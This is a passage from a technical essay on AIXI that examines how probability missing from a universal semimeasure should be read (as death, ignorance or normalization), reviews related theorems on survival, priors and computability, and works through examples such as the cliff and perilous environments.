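In that last example, all of the missing probability came from a program that describes a real danger. A universal mixture also contains programs that stop for reasons unrelated to the agent's safety, and if the loss is read as the probability of death, these programs also raise the estimated risk. To serve as a warning, the loss should be higher when the agent is in danger than when it is safe, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

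### Loss at simple histories

M loses mass after every string because some programs print that string and then stop. The shortest one for a string x needs about K(x) bits, so for some constant c above zero

M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1) ≥ c · 2^−K(x).

Wyeth observes that, informally, a sequence is likely to end after strings with a short description, and that many such strings have nothing to do with destruction.

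Suppose that an agent sits in an empty room and receives the same percept, 0, at every step, whatever it does. To describe its percepts after n steps, we only need to describe n. The number 2^20 has a short description because we only need to describe 20. Most numbers of about that size have no pattern, so a program has to contain their binary digits, which takes about 20 more bits. The lower bound on the lost mass is therefore about a million times higher at step 2^20 than at a typical step nearby, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine, even though nothing in the room changes.

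This compares only lower bounds, and the loss itself can be far higher. For example, a short program can run all programs of up to 1,000 bits in parallel. Whenever one of them halts after t steps, the main program prints more 0s until it has printed at least t in total. It prints nothing more after T zeros, where T is the longest running time among the programs that halt. Because the main program is short, the lost mass after T zeros is substantial. But K(T) is close to 1,000, because anyone who knew T could work out which of those programs halt, so the lower bound there is tiny.

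For large numbers, however, we can compare the losses themselves. A sequence can end only once, so the lost masses at the 2^k steps from 2^k up to 2^(k+1) add up to at most 1, and their average is at most 2^−k. The lost mass at step 2^k is at least a constant times 1/k², since K(k) grows no faster than about 2 log k, so when k is large it is far above the average for the steps that follow. Whether k = 20 is large enough depends on the machine. The semimeasure loss has the same peaks, because the program that prints 0 forever keeps M(000…0) above a fixed positive number, so dividing by M(000…0) changes the lost mass by at most a constant factor.

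On the death reading, then, AIXI in the empty room gives unusually high probabilities to dying at large powers of two.

Real dangers can have short descriptions too. Wyeth notes that an agent's destruction happens at most once, which makes it relatively easy to single out. If a robot has a battery gauge, a fairly short program can simulate the robot's world and stop when the gauge reads zero. But a program of about the same length can stop when the gauge reads 50, or when a clock strikes noon. Before noon, the noon program adds as much to the estimated risk of death at noon as the battery program adds to the risk at zero charge. It drops out of the mixture once the robot has lived through noon. The loss is higher at moments that are easy to describe, and only some of these are dangerous.

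### Destruction without loss

AIXI can also expect its hardware to be destroyed even when no probability is missing. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist". It acts on its environment from outside, and nothing there can overwrite its policy. The paper compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. Destroying the hardware would be like the screen going black while the player still sits in front of it.

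Wyeth argues that AIXI may think about its own hardware this way. If it concludes that a falling rock is about to crush the computer it runs on, it may predict blank percepts, as from broken sensors, or percepts that its actions no longer affect. The percepts continue in both cases, so predicting this destruction adds nothing to the semimeasure loss.

Whether a program predicts blanks or silence can depend on a detail of how it is written. A program that simulates the agent's surroundings, including the rock, has to extract one percept per round from the simulation. If it reads the voltage on a certain wire at fixed times, it prints blank percepts forever after the impact, because the voltage is zero. If it instead runs the simulation until the next signal arrives on the wire, it runs forever after the impact without printing, because no signal arrives. The two programs give the same percepts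 until the rock lands, so nothing the agent sees before then can change their relative weights. Only the program that waits for a signal adds to the loss.

A defender of the death reading could point out that an agent that still receives blank percepts isn't dead by Martin and colleagues' definition. But death in their sense then differs from the destruction of the agent. And if the rock does end the stream of percepts, an agent that expected blanks has underestimated its risk of death even by their definition.

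The agent's experience can favour the prediction that percepts will be blank, but never the prediction that they will end. If a cable comes loose and the camera sends black frames until someone repairs it, the agent's history then includes blank percepts. It can't include an example of percepts ending, because each percept that arrives, blank or not, rules out the programs that had stopped by then.

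Modeling the agent as part of its world still leaves open whether the missing probability tracks danger to the agent. Meulemans and colleagues criticize "decoupled" agents, which treat their own policy as separate from the world, and replace them with agents that predict their own actions as part of a "universe" containing both agent and environment. A hypothesis about such a universe can represent the crushed computer as the source of the agent's decisions. But it must still specify what follows the agent's last real percept, and a program can do that by producing no further output or by producing a default symbol.

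### What survival does to the estimate

Martin and colleagues prove three theorems about how the loss changes while the agent stays alive. They call an environment *safe* if it is a measure, so that the agent cannot die in it, and *risky* otherwise.

By Theorem 9, if the true environment is computable and safe, L_ξ goes to zero with probability 1, whatever actions the agent takes. This happens because ξ's probabilities for the next percept converge to the true ones, which sum to one.

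The other two theorems compare a risky environment μ with μ_norm, the safe environment that Solomonoff's rule produces from it. Each percept's probability under μ is 1 − L_μ(ha) times its probability under μ_norm. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the weight of μ relative to μ_norm by 1 − L_μ(ha) in every round the agent survives. This relative weight never rises (Theorem 10), and it falls whenever the agent survives a round with a nonzero risk of death under μ.

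Suppose μ kills the agent with probability 1/2 in every round, and the mixture contains only μ and μ_norm, with equal initial weights.

| Rounds survived | Weight of μ | Estimated risk in the next round | Chance of surviving this long in μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 | 1/1024 |

If the agent is in μ, the true risk is 1/2 in every row, but the agent's estimate of that risk falls as it survives more danger.

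Equal starting weights are plausible. As long as the agent always has some chance of surviving, a fixed piece of code can turn any program that computes μ into one that computes μ_norm. The shortest program for μ_norm is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one for μ, so μ_norm's starting weight is at most slightly lower.

L_ξ also goes to zero in computable risky environments (Theorem 11). Martin and colleagues take the squared difference between the predictions of ξ and μ_norm in each round and show that the expected total over all rounds is at most ln 2 · K(μ_norm). Because the total is finite, the differences shrink to zero, and because μ_norm has no loss, L_ξ does too. An agent that survives long enough ends up with the same estimate of its chance of dying in a deadly environment as in a safe one.

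### The phrase "with μ-probability 1"

Martin and colleagues state Theorem 11 "with μ-probability 1", but their proof shows that the estimate L_ξ goes to zero with μ_norm-probability 1, where μ_norm is μ conditioned in each round on the arrival of another percept. The theorem needs this correction because a limit over infinitely many rounds makes sense only for endless histories, and these can have μ-probability 0, as they do when the agent has a 1/2 chance of dying in every round.

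The correction makes the theorem less surprising. Some risky environments give endless survival a positive probability. For example, if the risks of death at successive steps are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the agent has about a 58% chance of living forever. On almost every endless history that μ can produce, the true risks have a finite sum and therefore go to zero, so AIXI's estimate is correct when it also goes to zero.

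AIXI can be wrong in the limit only if the risks do not fade, and an agent facing such risks eventually dies with probability 1. For a mortal agent, the more useful question is how large the estimates can be over a finite life.

### A limit on the total loss

A bound on the sum of the losses follows from the mixture containing every computable measure. It does not follow from the bound on squared differences, because if the loss in round t were 1/t, the squares would have a finite sum but the losses would add up to infinity.

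Let ρ be a measure with weight w in the mixture, and fix the agent's policy. As with plain sequences, ξ(h) ≥ w · ρ(h) for every history h, so

ln(ρ(h) / ξ(h)) ≤ ln(1/w).

Now average the left side over the histories of n rounds that ρ produces. Because ρ(h) and ξ(h) are products of conditional probabilities, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per round. (If ξ gives the empty history a value below 1, there is one more term, which is positive and only tightens the bound.) After a history h and an action a, the expected term for the next round is the *relative entropy*

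D = Σ ρ(e | ha) · ln(ρ(e | ha) / ξ(e | ha)), summing over all percepts e.

We can write ξ(e | ha) as (1 − L) · ξ_norm(e | ha), where L is the semimeasure loss L_ξ(ha). This separates the loss from the rest:

D = −ln(1 − L) + Σ ρ(e | ha) · ln(ρ(e | ha) / ξ_norm(e | ha)).

The sum on the right compares two proper distributions, so it is never negative. And −ln(1 − L) is at least L. Each round's relative entropy is therefore at least as large as its loss, and adding up the rounds gives

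E_ρ(L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + …) ≤ ln(1/w),

where L_t is the loss in round t and E_ρ is the expectation under ρ.

If ρ has weight 2^−100, the expected losses over an endless life total at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69.3. Each round with a loss of 1/2 or more uses up at least ln 2 of this limit, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 100. The peaks in the empty room are compatible with the limit, because losses of order 1/k² at the steps 2^k have a finite sum.

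The limit depends on the weight of ρ, not on how dangerous the true environment is. For example, if an environment μ has a constant risk of death of 0.001 per round and μ_norm has weight 2^−100, the true risks add up to 100 over 100,000 rounds. AIXI's estimates add up to at most 69.3 on average under μ_norm, so AIXI must underestimate the total risk on average.

But an agent in μ survives 100,000 rounds with a probability below 10^−43. The chance of surviving risks that add up to S is at most e^−S, so the probability that an agent survives true risks adding up to more than ln(1/w) is at most w. The limit alone therefore forces AIXI to underestimate the danger only on histories that almost no agent survives. In the table, the estimate is too low much sooner because μ has a safe rival of similar weight.

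### What a survivor should believe

Martin and colleagues attribute the falling estimate to an "observation selection effect". Only the agent's death could favour μ over μ_norm, and the agent can never learn from that. A defender of the death reading can add that this effect does not depend on semimeasures. If the missing probability is assigned to an explicit death percept instead, each round without that percept still lowers the weight of the risky environment by the same factor. Any Bayesian whose only evidence is its own survival will make the same error if it is in danger.

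The agent may not even be making a mistake. If 1,024 agents start in the environment μ from the table and another 1,024 start in μ_norm, then after ten rounds about one agent is left in μ and all 1,024 are left in μ_norm. A survivor that believes it is in μ_norm will be right about 1,024 times out of 1,025. The estimate in the last row of the table, 1/2050, equals the survivors' average risk of dying in the next round.

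A correct estimate of the probability of death would also fall as the agent survives, so Theorems 10 and 11 do not count against interpreting the missing probability as the probability of death.

However, this answer doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. The survivors' confidence is justified because the experiment puts equal numbers of agents in the two environments, which matches the equal weights in the prior. With a million agents in μ for each one in μ_norm, about 99.9% of the survivors after ten rounds would still be in μ, and the same belief would be badly wrong. The answer is therefore only as reliable as the prior weights, which for AIXI come from program length.

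Someone who has safely crossed a busy road 10,000 times can still learn the risk from accident statistics. AIXI can also watch other machines get crushed and conclude that the same could happen to its own. But this evidence about what rocks do to computers supports the program that reads the wire at fixed times just as much as the program that waits for the next signal. The share of the forecast that appears as missing probability therefore still depends on the two programs' prior weights.

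### The cliff

The theorems apply only to the actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-action environment, in which walking on is always safe and produces the percept e, while jumping off a cliff causes certain death and produces no percept. If AIXI never jumps, its history consists of repeatedly walking on and receiving e.

No probability goes missing on this history, and a rival environment in which the jump is harmless gives the history the same probability, so the ratio of the two environments' weights never changes. If the weights are equal at the start and there are no other environments, AIXI estimates the risk of jumping at 1/2 in the first round and still at 1/2 after a million rounds. It therefore never becomes certain that it can't die, even though it is certain that it will survive if it keeps walking.

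Martin and colleagues take μ_norm as the harmless rival, but μ_norm is undefined after the jump because Solomonoff's rule divides zero by zero there. Any computable environment in which some percept follows the jump can serve as the rival instead. They also write that AIXI will never jump, but this holds only if AIXI expects little reward from jumping. Suppose walking brings a reward of 0.3 in every round, and in the rival environment jumping brings a reward of 1 in every round forever. If AIXI gives the two environments equal weight, jumping has an expected reward of 0.5 per round, so AIXI jumps.

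In the example, the loss stays high at the action that kills, but this doesn't by itself support the death reading, because the loss would stay just as high for a harmless action that AIXI never tried. For instance, a door next to the cliff might lead to a garden, while AIXI gives equal weights to an environment in which going through the door ends the percepts and one in which it doesn't. As long as AIXI stays outside, its estimate of the risk remains at 1/2 there too. Unless other percepts carry information about what lies beyond the door or the cliff, the loss after an untried action reflects only the prior.

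An agent has to judge whether an action is fatal before trying it. Its safety therefore depends most on its estimates for untried actions, which are not corrected by its survival.

### The choice of universal machine

The prior depends on the universal machine, which fixes the length of every program. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that if ξ is a universal mixture and ρ is any lower semicomputable environment, then qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture, for any q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 that add up to at most 1. We can therefore give any such environment a weight as close to 1 as we like without losing universality.

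Their *dogmatic prior* uses this freedom to make AIXI obey an arbitrary computable policy π. They construct an environment ν that copies ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν sends the agent to "hell", which means a reward of 0 in every later round. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

for a small number ε. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights, and ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε) forever. AIXI with this mixture follows π for as long as ξ promises more than ε for doing so.

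The same construction works for the semimeasure loss if ν returns no percept after a deviation instead of sending the agent to hell. The values do not change, by the equivalence that Martin and colleagues proved, but the loss after any deviation is now at least 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.99 for ε = 0.01. If π is the policy of always turning right, AIXI puts the risk of dying from a left turn at 99%, however harmless left turns are and however long it has been turning right.

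We can just as easily make AIXI underestimate a real danger. In the cliff environment, let ρ be the rival in which the jump is harmless, and suppose AIXI uses the mixture 0.01ξ + 0.99ρ. Since ρ assigns probability 1 to every percept on the safe path, its posterior weight never drops below 0.99 there. AIXI's estimate of the risk of jumping is therefore at most 0.01.

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* removes the differences between actions. For an agent with two actions, their machine first reads a random key of m bits, then swaps the agent's action in each round where the key has a 1. Averaged over all keys, the first m percepts do not depend on what the agent does. Leike and Hutter use this to make every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about the first m rounds. It also makes the loss in these rounds the same for every action, so jumping looks as dangerous as walking on.

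These machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter call the one behind the indifference prior unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits. A more natural machine might give better estimates, but they report that attempts to find a criterion for a natural universal machine have so far failed.

Along the agent's own history, the choice of universal machine matters less in the long run. If one machine can imitate another with 1,000 extra bits, it gives each measure at least 2^−1000 times the weight that the other machine does. The limit on the expected total loss then rises by at most 1,000 · ln 2, or about 693. The loss still goes to zero for both machines, but a limit that much higher guarantees little to an agent that lives for 500 rounds. For plain sequences, Sterkenburg similarly notes that the ratio between the probabilities two universal machines give any particular finite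 sequence can be "literally anything", depending on the machines. For actions the agent does not take, there is no guarantee even in the long run. In sequence prediction, theorems show that the choice of machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter conclude that no such theorem is possible for AIXI's behaviour.

The loss could be more informative if the machine expressed what the user already knows, as Solomonoff thought it should. A designer who knows what could destroy an agent could choose a machine on which most of the short programs that stop do so after such events. The loss would then be a reasonable warning of the dangers the designer had thought of. For any other danger, it would still depend on which programs happen to be short.

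## What the agent does under each reading

An agent that has settled on its probabilities, including the probability that no percept will come, still needs a value for histories that end. The readings assign different values to these histories, so agents with identical beliefs can choose different actions. This happens even in a very simple environment that the agents know completely.

### Two ways to count rewards

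The recursive value function weights each reward by the probability that the agent lives to receive it. Hutter's 2005 textbook on universal artificial intelligence instead defined AIXI with an infinite horizon by the iterative value function:

W_ν(h) = (1/Γ_t) lim Σ (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) · ν(e_t … e_m | h), as m goes to infinity.

The sum runs over all strings of percepts from round t to round m, and the policy supplies the actions. (The letter W follows Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. In the 2015 paper by Leike and Hutter, W is the recursive function and V the iterative one.)

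For any fixed m, the formula adds up the rewards the agent has earned by round m and multiplies the total by the probability of reaching round m. If the percepts stop at round m − 1, none of the rewards count, including those from the first round. As m grows, only histories that never end still contribute. Leike explains that the definition came from game-playing programs, which search to a fixed depth and score the positions they find there. This works when every line of play reaches that depth, and the two value functions agree if ν is a measure.

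Leike and Hutter describe the iterative function as conditioning on surviving forever. The function does ignore all other histories, but it doesn't divide by the probability of surviving, as ordinary conditioning would. Suppose an action leads with probability 1/2 to an endless life with a reward of 1 per round, and otherwise to no percept. The action is worth 1 given endless survival, but its iterative value is 1/2.

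Their Proposition 19 shows what the agent can lose by ignoring finite lives. An agent chooses once between two actions:

- Action α brings a reward of 1, after which there are no more percepts.
- Action β brings a small reward ε, after which the percepts continue forever with a reward of 0.

Since nothing the agent does later matters, it only has to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ε. Under the recursive rule, α is worth 1/ε times as much as β, so the agent takes α. Under the iterative rule, β keeps its value but α is worth 0, so the agent takes β, however small ε is. With ε = 0.001, it gives up 99.9% of the available reward to receive an endless series of percepts that are worth nothing to it.

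Under the iterative rule, a constant background hazard makes the agent indifferent between all policies. If the agent dies with probability 0.001 in every round whatever it does, it survives m rounds with probability 0.999^m, which goes to zero as m grows. Every policy then has an iterative value of 0, however much reward the agent would collect before dying. AIXI avoids complete indifference because its mixture also contains environments in which it can live forever, but these are the only environments that influence its choices under this rule.

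On the death reading, this is hard to defend, because a person who expects to die eventually still has reasons to prefer a good life to a bad one. Leike and Hutter conclude that the iterative agent fails to maximize expected reward, but their reason for replacing it was computability.

### How hard the agents are to compute

Leike and Hutter placed both versions of AIXI on the arithmetical hierarchy. The table gives their upper bounds for an agent with an infinite horizon. Δ⁰₄ is limit computability with an oracle that solves the halting problem for programs that have a halting oracle themselves.

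| Agent | Best policy | Policy within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with iterative values | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |
| AIXI with recursive values | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Agent that knows its environment, a computable measure | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |

The second column is always one level above the third because of ties. If two actions seem to have the same value, an agent that must take the best one has to find out whether the values are exactly equal, and closer estimates can never establish that. An agent that accepts an error of ε can stop when its estimates are close enough.

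The recursive rule lowers both entries for AIXI by one level, which makes the approximate agent limit computable. This works because discounting gives the rewards after some distant round m so little weight that the program can ignore them and only has to estimate the probabilities of finitely many histories. Under the iterative rule, the program can't ignore the distant future, because an ending after round m also cancels the rewards from before it.

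Programs that may or may not stop printing show that the extra level is sometimes unavoidable. Leike constructs an environment ν that copies the universal mixture ξ until the observations spell out a number n. The agent then has two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 in every round forever. The second leads to a "conditional heaven", which gives a reward of 1 per round for as long as a check succeeds. As in the proof about the measure mixture, the check could be whether program n halts on each input in turn.

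Under the iterative rule, heaven is worth 1 if program n halts on every input and 0 if it fails to halt on even one, such as the billionth. Leike puts ν into the new mixture ½ν + ⅛ξ. The values of the two actions differ by 1/2 in ν, which contributes a difference of 1/4 to the mixture. ξ can offset at most 1/8, so a gap of at least 1/8 remains. A policy within 1/9 of the best must therefore choose heaven exactly when program n halts on every input, and no ordinary program can determine this, even in the limit. Under the recursive rule, a heaven that ends after a billion rounds is worth almost as much as one that never ends, so the agent only needs to know whether program n halts on the first few inputs.

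This proof covers only universal machines built for the purpose, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI isn't computable on any universal machine, whichever value function it uses. Suppose it were. Then a program could compute an environment that gives reward 0 for as long as the agent follows AIXI's policy, and reward 1 in every round after the first deviation. In this environment, AIXI learns to predict its percepts, so the reward it expects falls towards 0. But the environment assigns probability 1 to every percept that occurs, so its weight never falls below its initial value w, and the value of deviating is always at least w. Eventually deviating has a higher expected value than following the policy, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI's policy is optimal.

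The computability results favour the recursive rule over the iterative one, but they don't favour the death reading over the other readings. If the discount weights are computable, the same truncation works with negative rewards or with any fixed computable reward for each round after death.

### The perilous environment

All the rules can be compared in Wyeth and Hutter's example of a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise no percept arrives, then or later. The discount weights are γ_t = 2^−t, so they add up to 1.

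An agent that always takes action 1 faces no missing probability, and every rule gives its policy the same value:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes action 2 is still receiving percepts in round t with probability 2^−t. Its value depends on the rule.

Under the **iterative** reading, a surviving agent has earned 2 · (1 − 2^−m) by round m, and it survives that long with probability 2^−m. The product of the two goes to 0 as m grows, so the policy's value is 0.

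Under the recursive reading, each reward is weighted by the probability that it arrives. Round t contributes 2 · 2^−t · 2^−t = 2 · 4^−t, and the sum over all rounds is 2 · 1/3 = 2/3.

Under the **Choquet** reading, the agent keeps the rewards it has received, and the adversary fills every silent round with the lowest reward, which is 1 here. Silent rounds make up a discounted share D = Σ 2^−t · (1 − 2^−t) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 of the future. The policy has value 2/3 + 1 · 2/3 = 4/3, where the first term comes from the rewards received and the second from the silent rounds.

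Under the **normalized** reading, Solomonoff's rule divides the reward's probability of 1/2 by itself, so the reward of 2 becomes certain in every round and the policy is worth 2.

Wyeth and Hutter work out the values 1 and 2/3 and note that the Choquet value is greater than 2/3. The other figures follow from the same probabilities.

The first two rules favour action 1, and the last two favour action 2. Switching between the actions doesn't help under any of the rules. For example, suppose an agent on the death reading takes action 2 once and then always takes action 1. With probability 1/2 it gets a reward of 2 followed by endless rewards of 1, and otherwise it gets nothing. The value of this policy is 1/2 · (1 + 1/2) = 3/4, which is better than always taking action 2 but worse than never taking it.

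In this example, an agent using the Choquet rule takes a risk that it would reject under the death reading, even though the Choquet rule is meant to be the pessimistic one. The forum post *AIXI with general utility functions* describes its agents as following a max-min rule, which means choosing the policy with the highest worst-case expectation. But the rule is pessimistic only about which percepts will arrive, and it assumes that some percept will. If action 2 destroys the agent half the time, a policy with a Choquet value of 4/3 earns only 2/3 on average.

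The result also depends on whether the danger comes before or after the reward. If action 2 gave its reward first and the percepts then stopped with probability 1/2, the agent would receive the reward in round t with probability 2^−(t−1). The recursive value of always taking action 2 would double to 4/3, and the agent would prefer it under the death reading too.

### Subtracting 3 from every reward

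Now subtract 3 from both rewards, so that action 1 pays −2 and action 2 pays −1 when its percept arrives. Always taking action 1 is worth −2 under every rule. The values of always taking action 2 follow from the same calculations:

- The iterative value is −1 · (1 − 2^−m) · 2^−m in the limit, which is still 0.
- The recursive value is −1 · 1/3 = −1/3.
- The Choquet value is −1/3 + (−2) · 2/3 = −5/3, because the worst possible reward is now −2.
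- The normalized value is −1.

| Rule | Always action 2, original rewards | Preferred action | Always action 2, rewards lowered by 3 | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Recursive (death) | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 | 2 |
| Choquet (ignorance) | 4/3 | 2 | −5/3 | 2 |
| Normalized | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Death state with a reward that shifts too | 2/3 | 1 | −7/3 | 1 |

Lowering every reward by 3 reverses the agent's preference under the recursive and iterative rules, but not under the Choquet and normalized rules. An endless life becomes worth 3 less, so for the policies to keep their order, a life that ends must also lose 3. Under the normalized rule, no life ends. Under the Choquet rule, the adversary's reward for the silent rounds falls along with the others. Under the recursive rule, the agent loses 3 only for the rounds in which it is alive. These make up 1/3 of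 the discounted future on the risky policy, so the policy's value falls by 1, from 2/3 to −1/3. Under the iterative rule, a life on the risky policy almost surely ends, and the policy's value does not fall.

The explicit death state of Martin and colleagues solves the problem if its reward is shifted by the same amount as the other rewards. The death reward then goes from 0 to −3, and the risky policy is worth −1/3 + (−3) · 2/3 = −7/3. This is less than the −2 from action 1, so the agent goes back to action 1.

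The theorems of Martin and colleagues about agents that avoid or seek certain death compare non-negative rewards with negative ones, but in the perilous environment the agent can switch from the safe policy to the risky one while all rewards are still positive. If we subtract k from every reward, the safe policy is worth 1 − k and the risky one (2 − k)/3 under the recursive rule, so the risky policy is better as soon as k is above 1/2. With k = 0.6, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, and the safe and risky policies are worth 0.4 and about 0.47, respectively.

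Death is still a loss for this agent, because every percept brings it a positive reward. Action 2 still gives one more unit of reward per round than action 1, but the future that the agent risks is now worth less. Adding a positive constant to every reward makes that future worth more. With a constant of 10, the safe policy is worth 11 and the risky one 4. With a large enough constant, the agent ranks policies almost entirely by how much of the discounted future they let it live through.

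### A utility for lives that end

On the death reading, the designer therefore has to decide how good or bad it is for a history to end. Wyeth and Hutter make this explicit by giving AIXI a *utility function* that assigns a number to every finite and infinite history. The recursive rule corresponds to the utility function that gives a finite history the discounted sum of its rewards.

A designer could assign each round after death a reward of c instead of 0. In the original perilous environment, always taking action 2 is then worth 2/3 + c · 2/3, and the agent takes the risk if c is above 1/2. Setting c = 1 gives the Choquet value, and setting c = 2 gives the normalized value. A normalized agent behaves here like one that expects to die but values being dead as much as continuing to earn the higher reward.

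The utility of an ending can also depend on what came before it. Suppose an agent has to build a bridge, and its utility is the discounted share of rounds in which the bridge stands. If the percepts stop after the bridge is finished, the designer may want to count the later rounds as though the bridge still stood, because the end of the agent's percepts doesn't make the bridge fall. If they stop earlier, the later rounds add no utility. This agent would accept a risk to itself after finishing the bridge that it wouldn't accept before.

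Some choices leave the agent with no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single undiscounted reward at a time of its choosing. The reward is 1 − 1/t if the agent collects it in round t. The agent should collect the reward at some point, but whenever it does, waiting one more round would have been better. The same problem arises if a designer wants an agent to shut itself down as late as possible and assigns utility 1 − 1/t to a life of t rounds and 0 to an endless life.

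Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous over both finite and infinite histories. The iterative rule is not continuous in this sense, because it assigns full value to an endless run of rewards of 1 but 0 to a run that stops after a billion rounds. Leike and Hutter can still rely on a best policy existing when rewards are between 0 and 1.

### What the Choquet form cannot express

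When a history ends, the Choquet integral always assigns it the utility of its worst continuation, so a designer who wants to assign a different utility can't use this integral.

The Choquet rule assigns too low a value in the bridge example. After the bridge is finished, the worst continuation is one in which it collapses in the next round, so the rule values the end of the percepts as if the bridge had collapsed.

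In the perilous environment, the recursive rule needs a lower value for each silent round, 0 instead of 1. The same problem arises with the shifted death state, where death gets −3 and the lowest reward in life is −2. More generally, a designer can't use a Choquet integral over the existing percepts to make silence worse than the worst percept.

We can get around this second limitation, but doing so exposes a weakness of the Choquet rule. Suppose we add 0 to the list of possible rewards in the perilous environment but never give it, and leave the probabilities of all the other percepts unchanged. The adversary can now fill the silent rounds with 0s, so the value of always taking action 2 drops from 4/3 to 2/3 and the agent switches to action 1. An agent on the ignorance reading can therefore change its behaviour because of a reward that no action ever brings. The designer still has to choose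 how bad a silent round is, and does so by choosing the list of percepts.

Even a longer list can't produce every utility function. The utility of the worst continuation never falls as a history grows, so no Choquet integral can represent a designer who would rather the agent stop now than later. The recursive rule with the lowered rewards expresses this preference. Stopping at once has utility 0, stopping after one round of action 2 has utility −1/2, and each additional round lowers the utility.

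### An agent that seeks surprise

For some goals, normalization is the rule that works, although it seems reckless in the perilous environment. Leike discusses an *entropy-seeking* agent, which has no rewards and tries to obtain percepts to which its mixture assigns low probability. It values a percept with probability p at −log p bits. The hope is that such an agent will explore, because surprising percepts usually carry information.

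In Leike's example, the agent gives equal weight to two environments and cares only about the next percept. After action α, the first environment returns the percept 0 with probability 0.1, the second returns 1 with probability 0.1, and each returns nothing otherwise. After action β, each returns 0 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so only α can reveal which environment the agent is in.

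Under the mixture, each of the two percepts after α has probability 0.05, so α is worth 2 · 0.05 · log 20, or about 0.43 bits, with logarithms to base 2. The single percept after β has probability 0.5, so β is worth 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 bits. The agent therefore takes β, from which it learns nothing.

Counting the missing probability as an explicit death percept makes the mistake larger. The agent then treats death as surprising too, so α is worth about 0.57 bits and β is worth 1 bit. The agent chooses β because its even chance of death is as surprising as a coin flip. After normalization, α gives two equally likely percepts and is worth 1 bit, while β gives a certain percept and is worth 0, so the agent chooses α.

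An agent that values information about its environment, instead of surprise, chooses action α here whether or not it normalizes. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and that percept identifies the true environment, so the expected information gain is 0.1 bits. Receiving no percept after α is equally likely in both environments, so it gives the agent no information about which one is true. Action β has an expected information gain of 0.
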